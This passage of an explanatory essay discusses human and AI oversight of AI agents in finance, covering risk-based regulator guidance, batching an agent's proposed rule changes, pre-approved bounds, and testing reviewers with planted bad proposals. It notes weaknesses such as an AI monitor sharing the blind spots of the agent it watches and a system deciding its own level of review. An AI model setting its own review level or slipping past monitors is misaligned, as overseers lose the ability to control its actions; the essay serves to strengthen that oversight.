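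Regulators mostly accept the objection for individual actions. According to The Asian Banker, the limits of human review at scale shaped the FSB's June draft, which points banks towards using AI to monitor AI. The final practices and the OCC's framework both reserve the closest oversight for the riskiest uses. Pan would similarly send a person any suspected fraud or large transfer to a new recipient, but let an agent collect documents without asking. He also cites Monetary Authority of Singapore guidelines that call for controls in proportion to risk, and a separate Singapore framework on how firms can authorise, record and escalate what agents do.

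This is a reasonable answer, but it has two weaknesses. An AI monitor may share the blind spots of the agent it watches, as Claudius's manager did. Somebody also has to decide which actions are risky, and if the system does this itself, it in effect sets its own level of review.

The objection about speed is much weaker for changes to the rules. Calder's software might decide 10,000 applications a day, and nobody could read them all, but the cut-off it applies doesn't need to change even once a week. If it changed four times a year, a person could spend a whole day on each change. An agent can *propose* a new cut-off every hour, but Calder loses very little by collecting the proposals and considering them together at the end of the quarter.

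Some settings have to change quickly, such as an interest rate during a shortage or a filter during an attack. The FDA's design suits these best. People approve the formula, the bounds and the test beforehand, while they have time to think, and the software then acts within them. This is harder than approving one change, because reviewers have to imagine what the formula would do in conditions that haven't occurred yet. But they only have to do it once for each plan, so repeated requests don't wear them down.

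Firms could also measure whether their reviewers are paying attention, as the title of Pan's article suggests. He wants evidence of where human checks catch serious problems and where they only add delay. Calder could gather it by slipping a deliberately bad proposal into every fifty and counting how many its staff catch, much as Anthropic did with dangerous commands. Rejection rates alone can't provide this evidence. If staff catch nine in ten of the bad proposals, their approval is worth the time it takes, but if they catch one in ten, Calder should send them fewer proposals or stop counting their approval as a control.
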